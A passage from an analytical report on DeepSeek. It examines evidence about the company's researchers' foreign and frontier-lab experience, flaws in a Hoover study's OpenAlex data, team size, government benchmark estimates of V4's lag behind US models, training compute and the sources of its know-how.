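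By early December no press report appears to have named a DeepSeek recruit from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had all hired senior people from Google or OpenAI. DeepSeek doesn't publish its employees' work histories, so reporters could have missed one. The September recruitment drive makes such a hire more likely, because an engineer with ten years' experience has had time to work for several employers, and in Beijing one of them could easily have been Microsoft.

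## How many of its researchers had worked abroad or at a frontier lab?

Press reports on individual hires cover only a handful of people. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on the rest. The study, which Stanford's Hoover Institution think tank published in April 2025 and updated in June 2026, traced the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers, from the company's first language model to R1. More than half appeared never to have studied or worked outside China. The study offers much less evidence on experience at frontier labs.

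### How the study worked

The data came from OpenAlex, a free online catalogue of research papers run by a non-profit. Papers usually name each author's university or employer. OpenAlex collects these affiliations, counts how often other papers cite each work, and uses software to group the papers into one profile per author. For someone who publishes often, this profile is a rough career history.

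Zegart and Johnston looked up 223 authors in February 2025. They found profiles for 211, and 201 of those listed at least one institution. They wrote software to sort each person's institutions by date, which gave paths such as "China, United States, China".

| Affiliations in the author's profile | Authors | Share of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| At least one Chinese institution | 197 | 98% |
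| At least one US institution | 49 | 24% |
| No Chinese institution | 4 | 2% |

By subtraction, 41 people had links to places outside China but none to the United States. A Stanford HAI policy brief on the same data gives the share with any Chinese affiliation as 89 per cent, but 197 out of 201 is 98 per cent.

Of the 49 people with a US affiliation, 31 had one for one year, nine for two to four years, and nine for five years or more. Only seven moved from China to the United States and stayed there. The most common path, taken by 19 people, was to start in China, go abroad and then return to China.

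These durations are rough because they are based on the dates of papers. A student who spent five years on an American doctorate but published only once could appear to have stayed for one year. If the software adds just one paper by someone else to a researcher's profile, a person who never left China can appear to have spent a year in America.

The percentages also include people who weren't researchers. About a quarter of V3's authors labelled data or worked on business and compliance.

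### When several people share a name

Name disambiguation means deciding which publications belong to which of several people who share a name. Software typically compares co-authors, subjects and institutions, and uses an author's ID number if they have registered one. Chinese names are particularly hard to disambiguate in the Latin alphabet because many different characters have the same spelling. For example, the surnames 张 and 章 both become Zhang, and many given names become Wei.

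Some DeepSeek staff seem to share names. *DeepSeek-V4* lists Yao Li twice as an author, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists Yao Li, Xinyu Yang and Zhixuan Chen twice each. The full list for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* appears in the references of *EverMine* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated paper on automated trading research. If three pairs of people share a name within one company, far more must do so among all the world's published researchers.

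Initials make the problem worse. The study places one "Y. Q. Wang" at a university in Mainz, Germany, and links a "B. Zhang" to the University of Southern California between 2007 and 2022. Thousands of researchers could publish under either name.

Liang Wenfeng's entry is the easiest to check. The study lists him as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but his known biography includes no time living in the US. His profile almost certainly includes papers by at least one other Wenfeng Liang.

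Liang belongs to what Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, the 31 people who co-wrote all five papers. Several other members' histories are also uncertain. For comparison, College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, a blog post on the staff's education, draws on personal websites and professional profiles.

| Key Team member | Foreign links in the Hoover study | Background according to College Towns |
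|---|---|---|
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at UCLA and Optica | University of Science and Technology of China; doctorate at Tsinghua |
| Dejian Yang | Pharmaron, a drug-research company, in Britain; University of Technology Sydney | A software laboratory at Beihang University, Beijing |
| Peiyi Wang | Boston College; still in the United States | Tianjin University; doctorate at Peking |
| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States; Microsoft Research in Britain | Sun Yat-sen University; doctorate run jointly with Microsoft Research Asia |
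| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Beihang University; doctorate at Tsinghua |
| Qihao Zhu | Carnegie Mellon University; an institution in Singapore | Doctorate at Peking |

Some of these differences may be harmless, since Shao and Zhu could have spent a few months abroad as visiting students, which a list of degrees would leave out. Xie's eight years in the United States are much harder to reconcile with a Chinese degree and a Chinese doctorate. Optica is a society for research on light, so the other Zhenda Xie is probably a physicist.

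Wang's entry conflicts with DeepSeek's own papers. Zegart and Johnston put Wang among those who had gone to the United States and stayed, but Wang was a core contributor to R1 in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-V4* lists Wang as a current team member more than a year later.

Guo's entry probably gives the wrong location. OpenAlex may have filed Guo's work at Microsoft Research Asia, which is in Beijing, under Microsoft's British laboratory. If so, the study counted time in Beijing as foreign experience, though Guo still had a link to a frontier lab in the wider sense.

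The study's list of US institutions has similar problems. At least 11 of the 65 are medical institutions or drug companies, including Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and Amgen. That is a lot for a company that builds chatbots, even though an AI researcher might work with a hospital on reading scans.

Two other entries, Creative Commons and ORCID, can't be explained by namesakes. Creative Commons writes copyright licences, and ORCID issues identification numbers to researchers. Both names appear in the small print of many papers, so software probably mistook them for employers.

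The errors seem to be worst among people recorded as having long American careers. Zegart and Johnston name three of the nine authors who had US affiliations for at least five years, and all three cases (Xie, B. Zhang and Minghua Zhang) are doubtful. Minghua Zhang's record shows more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where a long-established atmospheric scientist has the same name.

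The four authors with no recorded time in China are also odd, because a job at DeepSeek would normally count as work in China. All four names were still on V4's author list in 2026, one marked as having left. The profiles either were incomplete or belonged to other people.

### What the errors do to the totals

Correcting the US share would require checking all 49 people. If, for example, a third of them, or about 16, were namesakes, 33 people would have real US links and the US share would fall from 24 per cent to about 16 per cent. If those 16 had otherwise worked only in China, the share with purely Chinese careers would rise from 55 per cent to 63 per cent.

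Some of the foreign links are certainly real. College Towns found that Xingchao Liu earned a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and that Zijun Liu, who had left DeepSeek by the time of the R1 paper, had been a visiting student at Stanford.

OpenAlex also misses people, which lowers the total. Many internships produce no paper, and when one does, the student may list only a university as their affiliation. Engineers who write software can be even harder to trace. Zizheng Pan, the former Nvidia intern, is one of V3's authors, but the study's list of US institutions doesn't include Nvidia.

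Suppose also that ten authors had spent time in the United States without leaving a record in OpenAlex. Adding them to the 33 brings the share back up to 21 per cent. A total can therefore be roughly right even when many of the names behind it are wrong. That may be enough for a debate about immigration policy, but an inspector looking for particular experts needs the right names.

### Were the staff really inexperienced?

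Zegart and Johnston also used OpenAlex to challenge the idea that DeepSeek had succeeded with novices. They concluded that its researchers were "not so green after all". They compared DeepSeek's researchers with the 265 people listed as authors on the system card for OpenAI's o1, which describes how the company tested that model.

| Group | Median papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Median h-index |
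|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 24 | 249 | 1,059 | 7 |
| Key Team | 51 | 501 | 1,554 | 10 |
| OpenAI o1 authors | 16 | 338 | 4,403 | 6 |

An h-index of 7 means a person has seven papers with at least seven citations each. The median describes the person in the middle of the group, while a few famous researchers can raise the mean a lot, as they evidently do at OpenAI.

On these figures, the typical DeepSeek author had published more than the typical OpenAI author but had fewer citations. Only the Key Team has higher medians than OpenAI on every measure. But the Key Team consists of the people who stayed longest and contributed most often, so comparing it with OpenAI's whole list is unfair. A better comparison would use only OpenAI staff who had worked on several successive models.

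Mistaken identity also inflates the DeepSeek figures, because software that merges two people into one profile adds up their papers and citations. DeepSeek's authors supposedly averaged 61 papers each. If the research staff's average age was about 28, as Global Times reported, a typical author would have had to publish roughly ten papers a year from the age of 22. Some of the affiliations go back to 1989, before the average staff member was born. OpenAI's authors have more varied names, so the same error probably affects their figures less.

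Merging profiles can even create a false link between time in America and academic success. A merged profile tends to list more institutions and more papers, so it is more likely to include an American university and to look distinguished. Zegart and Johnston report that the authors with US affiliations were among the most accomplished in the group, with a mean of 101 papers each. Some of them may well be excellent, but merging errors alone would produce the same pattern.

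Even accurate citation counts wouldn't show whether someone had trained a large model. Much of the work at OpenAI never appears in a journal, and an engineer who has kept thousands of chips running for months may have no papers. But a strong doctoral student in AI can easily reach an h-index of 7 before taking a first job.

The study is compatible with Liang's account of his staff, since recent graduates and advanced doctoral students would have published papers. The citation figures are fair evidence that DeepSeek's researchers were not beginners in research, but weak evidence that they had much experience in industry.

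### The 2026 update

The update added the papers on V3.2 and V4, which brought the number of authors to 356. According to the Hoover Institution, 271 of them had known affiliations, and 145 of those (53.5 per cent) had only Chinese ones. Eighty of the 271 (30 per cent) had a US affiliation, up from 24 per cent a year earlier.

The whole increase in the share with American experience could come from missing data, though DeepSeek may really have hired more such people. The share of authors with no known affiliation grew from about 10 per cent to 24 per cent. In the first study, the ten people who had a profile but no institution averaged about four papers each, so Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior. Leaving out junior people makes the rest look more international. If none of the 85 missing authors had been to the United States, the US share of all 356 would be 22 per cent, the same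 as the 2025 share on that assumption.

Among people who had moved between countries, 70 per cent ended up in China. The update also found that people who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to remain there. That result rests partly on 13 people who had spent five or more years there, a small group even if every profile is correct.

The median number of citations rose from 249 to 681. Hoover attributes part of this rise to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. Everyone listed as an author on a paper gets full credit for its citations, including someone who labelled data for it. After R1 became famous, a person could have a high citation count just from having worked at DeepSeek, so the count is weak evidence of experience before joining.

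The update's account of the Key Team can't be right as it stands. Hoover reports that the "31-member Key Team that appears on all seven papers" kept its size. The 2025 study found only 31 people who co-wrote all of the first five papers, so the group could still number 31 only if every one of them also co-wrote V3.2 and V4.

*DeepSeek-V4* names 30 of the 31 people on the 2025 Key Team list as authors, so no more than 30 people can have worked on all seven papers. The missing person is Fuli Luo, and College Towns lists her among those who had already left when DeepSeek published R1. *DeepSeek-V4* marks three of the 30 (Bingxuan Wang, Chong Ruan and Daya Guo) as having left. Those three are missing from the V4.1-Flash list, which has 27 of the original 31.

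Hoover may have changed its rules for who counts as an author, since it mentions a stricter criterion for the update. It may also have matched names differently, or simply made a mistake. Other figures for the Key Team changed in ways that are hard to explain by events:

- In 2025, Zegart and Johnston had affiliations for 28 members, and 14 of them had worked only in China. In 2026 the number was ten out of 31.
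- The 2025 study gave the team's median as 501 citations. The update gives the earlier figure as roughly 700.

The share of all authors with purely Chinese careers fell from 55.2 to 53.5 per cent, a change too small to mean much. Some of it probably comes from the database, because OpenAlex regularly revises its profiles. Researchers moving abroad could also lower the share, but most of the original team were still at DeepSeek.

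### Foreign study and frontier-lab work

Experience abroad and experience at a frontier lab overlap only partly. Xingchao Liu had an American doctorate, but College Towns mentions no frontier lab in his background. Guo was connected to Microsoft through a doctorate in China. Pan had both, with a doctorate from Monash University in Australia and an internship at Nvidia.

The study's list of 65 US institutions includes Google once, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. It also includes Intel and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, but neither is a frontier lab in either sense.

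Even the Google entry does not clearly show that a former Google researcher worked at DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston list Google as the person's current affiliation in early 2025 and do not name the person. The researcher could have left DeepSeek for Google, in which case tracking former Google employees would not have found them at DeepSeek. The entry could also belong to someone else with the same name. Even if the person did work at Google, the job may not have been at Google DeepMind, since Google is a large company.

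The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic from the list is better evidence that DeepSeek's researchers had not worked at a frontier lab, strictly defined. A prominent researcher from either company would probably have published a paper listing that affiliation. An engineer might not have, so the list can't rule out every former employee. The list also covers only institutions in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

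The list is of little use for the wider definition. The most likely route from a frontier lab to DeepSeek was through Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, which would not appear on a list of American institutions even if every profile were perfect.

### The core contributors to R1

The R1 paper lists 18 core contributors separately from its other authors. They are a better group to check than the whole pool because they probably did more of the decisive work and are few enough to look up one by one.

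College Towns found degrees for 12 of the 18. All 12 had studied in China, including Junxiao Song, whose doctorate was from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Seven had doctorates and the other five had master's degrees. Four had studied at Peking University. For Dejian Yang, it found only the laboratory at Beihang, and for the remaining five it found no educational history.

This evidence, which does not rely on OpenAlex, supports the claim that DeepSeek relied on people educated in China. It also extends Liang's remark about V2 to the central group behind R1, at least for degrees. Short visits abroad could still be missing.

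None of the 18 has a known connection to a frontier lab in the strict sense. College Towns mentions no job or internship at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It also mentions none at Nvidia or Alibaba, although Alibaba would not count as a frontier lab under either definition.

In the wider sense, at least three of the 18 had a connection, all through Microsoft while they were students. Guo did the joint doctorate, and Zhibin Gou and Zhihong Shao were interns there when they wrote *ToRA*, a 2023 paper on teaching language models to solve mathematical problems with software tools.

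Three is a minimum, because College Towns focuses on education and hardly covers jobs. Someone who had spent five years at Microsoft between a doctorate and DeepSeek could appear there only as a graduate of a Chinese university. The real number is probably higher, because many of the group studied at Peking, Tsinghua or Beihang, all in the same part of Beijing as Microsoft's laboratory, where students from these universities often intern.

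Four researchers, Guo, Yang, Zhu and Shao, were core contributors to both R1 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the company's 2024 programming model. Zegart and Johnston took this as a likely sign of their central, long-term influence at DeepSeek. Two of the four had spent time at Microsoft as students.

Outside the core group, Zhenda Xie, a member of the Key Team, had been a research intern at Microsoft Research Asia. College Towns also traced the academic advisers that some staff named and found that several worked for Microsoft, including Han Hu and Zheng Zhang at the Beijing laboratory. Including Pan, who interned at Nvidia, at least five DeepSeek authors had trained at a frontier lab in the wider sense. All five did so as students or interns, so a list of former employees would probably have missed them.

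## How large was the team, and how close to the frontier did it come?

DeepSeek named 86 authors on the paper about its first language model and 318 on the paper about V4. For each release, the table lists the author count and the newest closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) that DeepSeek claimed its main version matched or beat. The last column gives that model's age at the time, a rough measure of how far behind DeepSeek was by its own account.

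| Release | Date | Authors | Research and engineering | Closed model matched or beaten | Its age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | November 2023 (paper January 2024) | 86 | not stated | GPT-3.5 | 12 months |
| V2 | May 2024 | 156 | 105, plus 2 with mixed roles | none claimed | n/a |
| V3 | December 2024 | 197 | 148, plus 2 with mixed roles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 months |
| R1 | January 2025 | 194 | not stated (18 core contributors) | OpenAI's o1 | 1 month |
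| V3.2 | December 2025 | 262 | 211 | GPT-5 | 4 months |
| V4 | April 2026 (preview) | 318 | 270 | GPT-5.2 | 4 months |

Zegart and Johnston counted the authors up to R1. The last two counts come from the author lists in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4*.

### Who is on an author list?

The number of authors rose from 86 to 156 in early 2024 mostly because DeepSeek changed whom it credited. The first paper listed another 53 people in business, compliance, data annotation and design separately from its authors, while V2 included such staff in its author list. If the original 86 were all technical staff, which seems likely, the technical team grew from 86 to 107.

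V3's author list includes 30 annotators, who label training data, and V3.2's includes 27. V4's list has no such category, and almost none of the 27 names reappear, so the total of 318 understates how much the technical staff grew. DeepSeek may have handed annotation to contractors or stopped crediting the people who do it.

The lists also include people who had left. DeepSeek marks ten of V4's authors as departed, and three of them (Chong Ruan, Jun Ran and Junlong Li) had already left when V3.2 came out. Cui Tianyi joined in March 2026 and is listed as an author of a model previewed in April. DeepSeek marked Yiyang Ma as departed on the V3 paper but lists the same name as a current team member on V3.2 and V4. This could be an intern who came back.

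The number of names on a paper can depend on the version. The R1 paper lists 194, but Zegart and Johnston found that its online listing adds five people and omits four of the 194.

The author list omits some contributors, such as "Dolly Deng and other testers", whom the company thanks in *DeepSeek-V4*. It could also omit contractors and High-Flyer staff who kept the older cluster running.

The lists are better evidence of who stayed. About 130 of the 150 people in research and engineering on V3 reappear on V4, if initials such as "Z.Z. Ren" stand for the obvious full names. They make up roughly half of V4's technical authors, and DeepSeek marks six of them as having left. Most of the know-how from V3 was therefore probably still in the company 16 months later.

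### Authors and employees

All the figures for DeepSeek's headcount come from the press.

| Organisation | Period | People | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, core team | early 2025 | about 150 | Global Times |
| DeepSeek, all staff | 2025 | under 200 | unnamed outside estimates in United Daily News |
| DeepSeek, all staff | by the release of V4 | over 300 | the Chinese news site Jiemian, cited by Global Times |
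| ByteDance's Doubao | mid-2026 | 2,000 | United Daily News |
| Anthropic | mid-2026 | 3,000 | United Daily News |
| OpenAI | mid-2026 | over 5,000 | United Daily News |

Global Times describes the 150 as the team behind R1. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, doesn't explain how its estimates were made.

Most of these figures match the author lists suspiciously well. V3 had 150 authors in research and engineering, the same number as the reported core team. Excluding people marked as departed, V3 lists 187 names and V4 lists 308, which fit the reported "under 200" and "over 300". Reporters may have counted the names, in which case the press figures don't independently confirm the lists.

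V3.2 is the exception. Although it came out in December 2025, it lists 254 people, excluding those who had left, which is well above 200. The estimate for 2025 may date from early in the year. The list could also include interns and outside annotators who were not employees.

In 2026, DeepSeek had about a seventeenth as many employees as OpenAI. That ratio exaggerates the difference between their model-building teams, because OpenAI's total also includes staff for sales, customer support, legal work and many products, and DeepSeek had little of that until 2025. The system card for o1 had 265 authors, and V4 had 270 in research and engineering. This comparison is also rough, because OpenAI was developing other models and its card may have left out many of the people who trained o1. But a few hundred people is probably a normal team size for a single leading model, and DeepSeek was unusual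 in having so few other employees.

### How close was R1?

DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed comparably on reasoning tasks to the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. R1 came out about five weeks after that version and four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1.

The timing made DeepSeek's gap to the frontier look small. Reasoning models had been available as products for only four months, so anyone who matched them was at most four months behind. OpenAI had also announced results in December for o3, a stronger successor, so DeepSeek was further behind OpenAI's internal models than behind the ones it had released.

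R1's lead on reasoning is also weaker evidence of how good the model was at other tasks. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated as comparable overall to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 trailed both on factual questions in English and was slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on engineering tasks. When the report came out, GPT-4o was seven months old and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was six months old.

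At the end of 2025 DeepSeek's claims were again strongest for reasoning. It rated V3.2 as comparable to GPT-5, and a variant, V3.2-Speciale, as level with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, released about two weeks earlier. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data and penalised long answers less. Speciale reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

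The IOI result took a lot of computation per problem. Contestants may submit up to 50 solutions per problem. DeepSeek had the model generate 500, discarded those that failed the sample tests or included an admission of failure, and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. The contest's rules allow this, but the result shows what the model can do with hundreds of attempts, whereas an ordinary user gets one.

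In the same paper, DeepSeek wrote that the lead of closed models over open ones appeared to be growing, especially on complex tasks. DeepSeek develops open models, so it had little reason to invent this, although it did introduce V3.2 as a partial remedy.

### V4 in outside tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4-Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and was about eight months behind the American frontier. It rated V4 close to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

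CAISI's method comes from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability *θ* and every task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then compared the best American and Chinese models over time. The American lead tended to be about eight months, so V4 left the gap roughly unchanged.

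CAISI scores a model's ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

The results on individual tests vary far more than the average suggests:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
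|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | translating programs into another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | expert science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | hard science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
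| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks, so that figure is less certain than the others.

### Why the estimates of the gap differ

There are at least three estimates of how far V4 was behind the frontier. CAISI read DeepSeek's published test results as putting the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In a passage about reasoning, DeepSeek wrote that V4 was three to six months behind. CAISI's own tests put it eight months behind.

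Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 did far worse than Opus 4.6 on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but beat it on four of the other six tests. Someone who used only those six tests could honestly report that V4 had caught up with a two-month-old American model.

CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five subject areas, and to each test within an area. In the table above, V4's three worst tests would carry half the total weight, with a fifth each for hacking and abstract puzzles and a tenth for PortBench. The mathematics tests share a fifth but hardly separate the models, because all the scores are above 90 per cent. The overall estimate used more tests, so its exact weights may differ, but these three could move the result by months.

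There are good reasons to take those three seriously. PortBench is not public, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A model can do well on a public test because its training text included the questions or close copies of them, but this is much less likely with private questions. CAISI also committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look weak, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

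CAISI is part of a government that competes with China over AI, and other choices it made could have lowered V4's scores. It ran the tool-use tasks with one standard agent program and a fixed limit on text per task, and V4 might have done better with software designed for it. But CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, and its finding roughly agrees with other estimates. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an American lead over China of about seven months.

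The Council also judged that V4 was not competitive with the American frontier and that the gap might be widening. That is compatible with CAISI's estimate of a steady eight-month lag, because a country that stays eight months behind falls further behind in ability if American progress speeds up. If V4 was about as good as GPT-5, the best American score had risen by around 460 points in the eight months since GPT-5's release.

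V4 is close to the frontier, and eight months is probably the best single estimate of how far behind it is. The gap is likely smaller in mathematics and larger in hacking, so a treaty that limited hacking ability would cover fewer projects like DeepSeek than one that limited mathematical ability. The estimate dates from spring 2026, and since then American companies have released stronger models and DeepSeek has released V4.1-Flash.

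### What V3's chip-hours cover

DeepSeek might have come this close because its researchers were very good, or because it had a lot of computing power. The best-known evidence for talent is the low cost of training V3. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or US$5.576 million at an assumed rental price of US$2 per GPU hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at US$2 an hour |
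|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning to predict text) | 2,664,000 | US$5.328 million |
| Extending how much text the model can take in at once | 119,000 | US$0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | US$0.01 million |

The hours are believable. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in those hours, each chip would have had to do about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a third of an H800's maximum in the usual 16-bit format. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses more detailed formulas and gets a similar answer, about 2.5 million hours. V3 was cheap to train, but its low cost doesn't imply that DeepSeek had some unknown method or hid most of the run.

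People misunderstood what the sum included. DeepSeek wrote that it covered only the official training run, not earlier research or *ablations*, experiments in which researchers change one part of a design to see whether it matters. The sum also excludes salaries, because it isn't a company budget.

One of those experiments suggests how large the missing cost was. V3 did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster than 16-bit ones but less precise. To check that the lower precision did no harm, DeepSeek trained a model with about 230 billion parameters on 0.9 trillion tokens, once in each format. If the model used 21 billion parameters for each token, as the similarly sized V2 did, the two runs together took about 2.3 × 10²³ operations, or 7 per cent of V3's main run. A dozen such checks would have used more than 80 per cent as much computing power as the main run.

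V3's post-training figure is also misleadingly low. DeepSeek used one of its R1-type models to teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 hours evidently don't include training that model. A year later, post-training for V3.2 cost more than 10 per cent as much as pre-training, against 0.2 per cent for V3. DeepSeek said open models trailed closed ones partly because they used too little computing power at this stage.

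### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in under two months. Over a full year, those chips would supply about 18 million GPU-hours, more than six times what V3 needed. High-Flyer's 10,000 older A100s are each about a third as fast, so they could add the equivalent of roughly 28 million H800-hours. The hardware the two companies have publicly described could therefore have done the work of V3's official run about 16 times in a year, if the fund had left all of it to DeepSeek.

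Outside estimates are much higher. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put DeepSeek's true computing costs at closer to half a billion dollars. That figure isn't directly comparable with US$5.6 million, because a company uses its chips for years and for many models. At US$2 an hour, half a billion dollars would pay for 250 million H800-hours, or about 28,500 chips running for a year. In the best-known estimate of the total, from early 2025, the chip analysts SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for the Chinese market.

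The lower figure is a minimum, since DeepSeek had no duty to describe every chip it used. The higher figures depend on what analysts could learn about purchases and rentals, and DeepSeek has not published a total to check them against. Export controls give it a reason not to, particularly if the disputed report about smuggled chips is true. The estimates range widely, from about 12,000 chips, most of them old, to 50,000 newer ones, but even the lowest is far more than a university department or an ordinary start-up could afford.

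By the same rule of thumb, V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as many operations as V3's. At V3's speed, that would take nearly 8 million H800-hours. DeepSeek's known chips could still provide that in a year, but it would leave much less for experiments.

Computing power therefore explains only part of DeepSeek's success. American frontier labs could spend far more on chips, so if chips alone decided the result, DeepSeek should have been more than a few months behind. Its staff must have used their hardware well or drawn on what others had already learned. The shortage of chips may do more to explain the remaining gap. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes part of the gap to this shortage, which fits Liang's complaint in 2024 that chips, rather than money, were the problem.

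The size of the staff is also a poor guide to the size of the project. In early 2025 DeepSeek's core team of 150 had about 80 chips per person, counting only the hardware that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had described. Because software runs the experiments, one researcher can keep hundreds of chips busy, and spending on hardware can grow much faster than the payroll. Global Times, citing the 21st Century Business Herald, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's next-generation Ascend chips at its data centre in Ulanqab. For a company of 300 people, that would be more than 500 chips each, although DeepSeek intends to use them to run its models, and there is no mention of training in the report.

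## Where did the team's know-how come from?

DeepSeek's researchers learned to train near-frontier models, although few of them are known to have worked at a frontier lab, even as interns. They could have learned from published papers, open models or the outputs of American models, at Chinese universities and company laboratories, or by trial and error on High-Flyer's chips. The more of the necessary knowledge is tacit, the less these sources could have replaced experienced colleagues.

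### What papers leave out

For the best-known study of tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins looked in the early 1970s at British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser with a published design. He found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone. Every team with a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one. In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to arms control, arguing that designing nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge and that the world could partly lose the skill if designers stopped practising.

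People who think frontier AI depends on hands-on experience point out that a paper usually describes the method that worked and omits the many that failed. They also argue that reading papers can't teach someone to recognise trouble. During a long training run, for example, the model's prediction error sometimes jumps, which researchers call a loss spike. The team then has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy, skip some data or make smaller changes to the parameters. A wrong choice can waste weeks of computing, and someone who has seen several spikes will probably choose better than someone who has only read about them.

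By late 2024, DeepSeek either had this kind of judgement or had designed V3 so well that the team hardly needed it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the team had no irrecoverable loss spikes while training V3 and never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

The missing knowledge should be easier to recover for a language model than for a laser. A laser builder has to reproduce a physical object by hand, while an AI engineer can download a working model, run it and compare their own version with it number by number. Small experiments take hours, so a beginner can make many mistakes in a year. But full-size training runs cost millions of dollars, so engineers get few chances to practise them.

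In his 2024 interview, Liang said that technology has no secrets but that copying it takes time and money. He gave Nvidia's chips as an example (ChinaTalk's translation).

### Published papers and open models

DeepSeek LLM, the company's first general-purpose language model, was close to a copy of Llama, the family of open-weight models that Meta began releasing in 2023. DeepSeek wrote in its paper that the model's detailed design largely followed Llama's. Both used the same arrangement inside each layer, mathematical functions and way of encoding word order. The larger version, DeepSeek 67B, had 95 layers, while Meta's comparable model had 80. DeepSeek also changed how the size of the parameter updates shrank during training.

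DeepSeek LLM relied heavily on know-how from Meta, which is a frontier lab in the wider sense. But DeepSeek could get this know-how by reading Meta's papers and code, and there is no sign that it hired anyone from Meta. Some of the know-how originally came from China. Llama encodes word order with rotary position embedding, a method that Jianlin Su and colleagues at a software company in Shenzhen published in 2021.

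Liang estimated that Llama's design was two generations behind the international frontier in training efficiency and running costs, so copying it would not have brought DeepSeek near the frontier. His interviewers told him that most Chinese companies did copy Llama, which he thought was reasonable for a company that wanted to launch products quickly.

In V2, DeepSeek replaced two of the main parts it had taken from Llama: attention and the large calculations that follow it in each layer. For the calculations, it used a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the model selects a few for each token. V2 therefore used only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token, whereas Llama used all of its parameters.

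Researchers at Google had already published mixture-of-experts designs. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains that DeepSeek's version splits each expert into several smaller ones and keeps a few experts active for every token. Splitting allows far more combinations of experts with the same amount of computation. With 16 experts and two active, there are 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, so that eight of 64 are active, there are about 4.4 billion. DeepSeek reported that V2 cost 42.5 per cent less to train than DeepSeek 67B.

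Most of the other main methods also started from something a frontier lab had published:

| Method | Earlier publication | DeepSeek's change |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of the model | Google, 2017 | Kept the overall design |
| Mixture of experts | Google, 2020 and 2021 | Smaller experts, some always active |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning | OpenAI, 2017 | Removed one of the models it needs |
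| Predicting several tokens ahead during training | Meta, 2024 | Predicts the extra tokens in sequence |

Everything in the table except Meta's work on predicting several tokens at once appeared before DeepSeek existed. By 2023 the strict frontier labs were publishing much less, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 that March left out the model's size, architecture and training method. DeepSeek could therefore read about the foundations of American models but had to work out much of the rest itself.

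Others also learned from DeepSeek. According to ChinaTalk, Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, was so impressed by the V2 paper that he used its training setup for his own models.

### Universities and company laboratories

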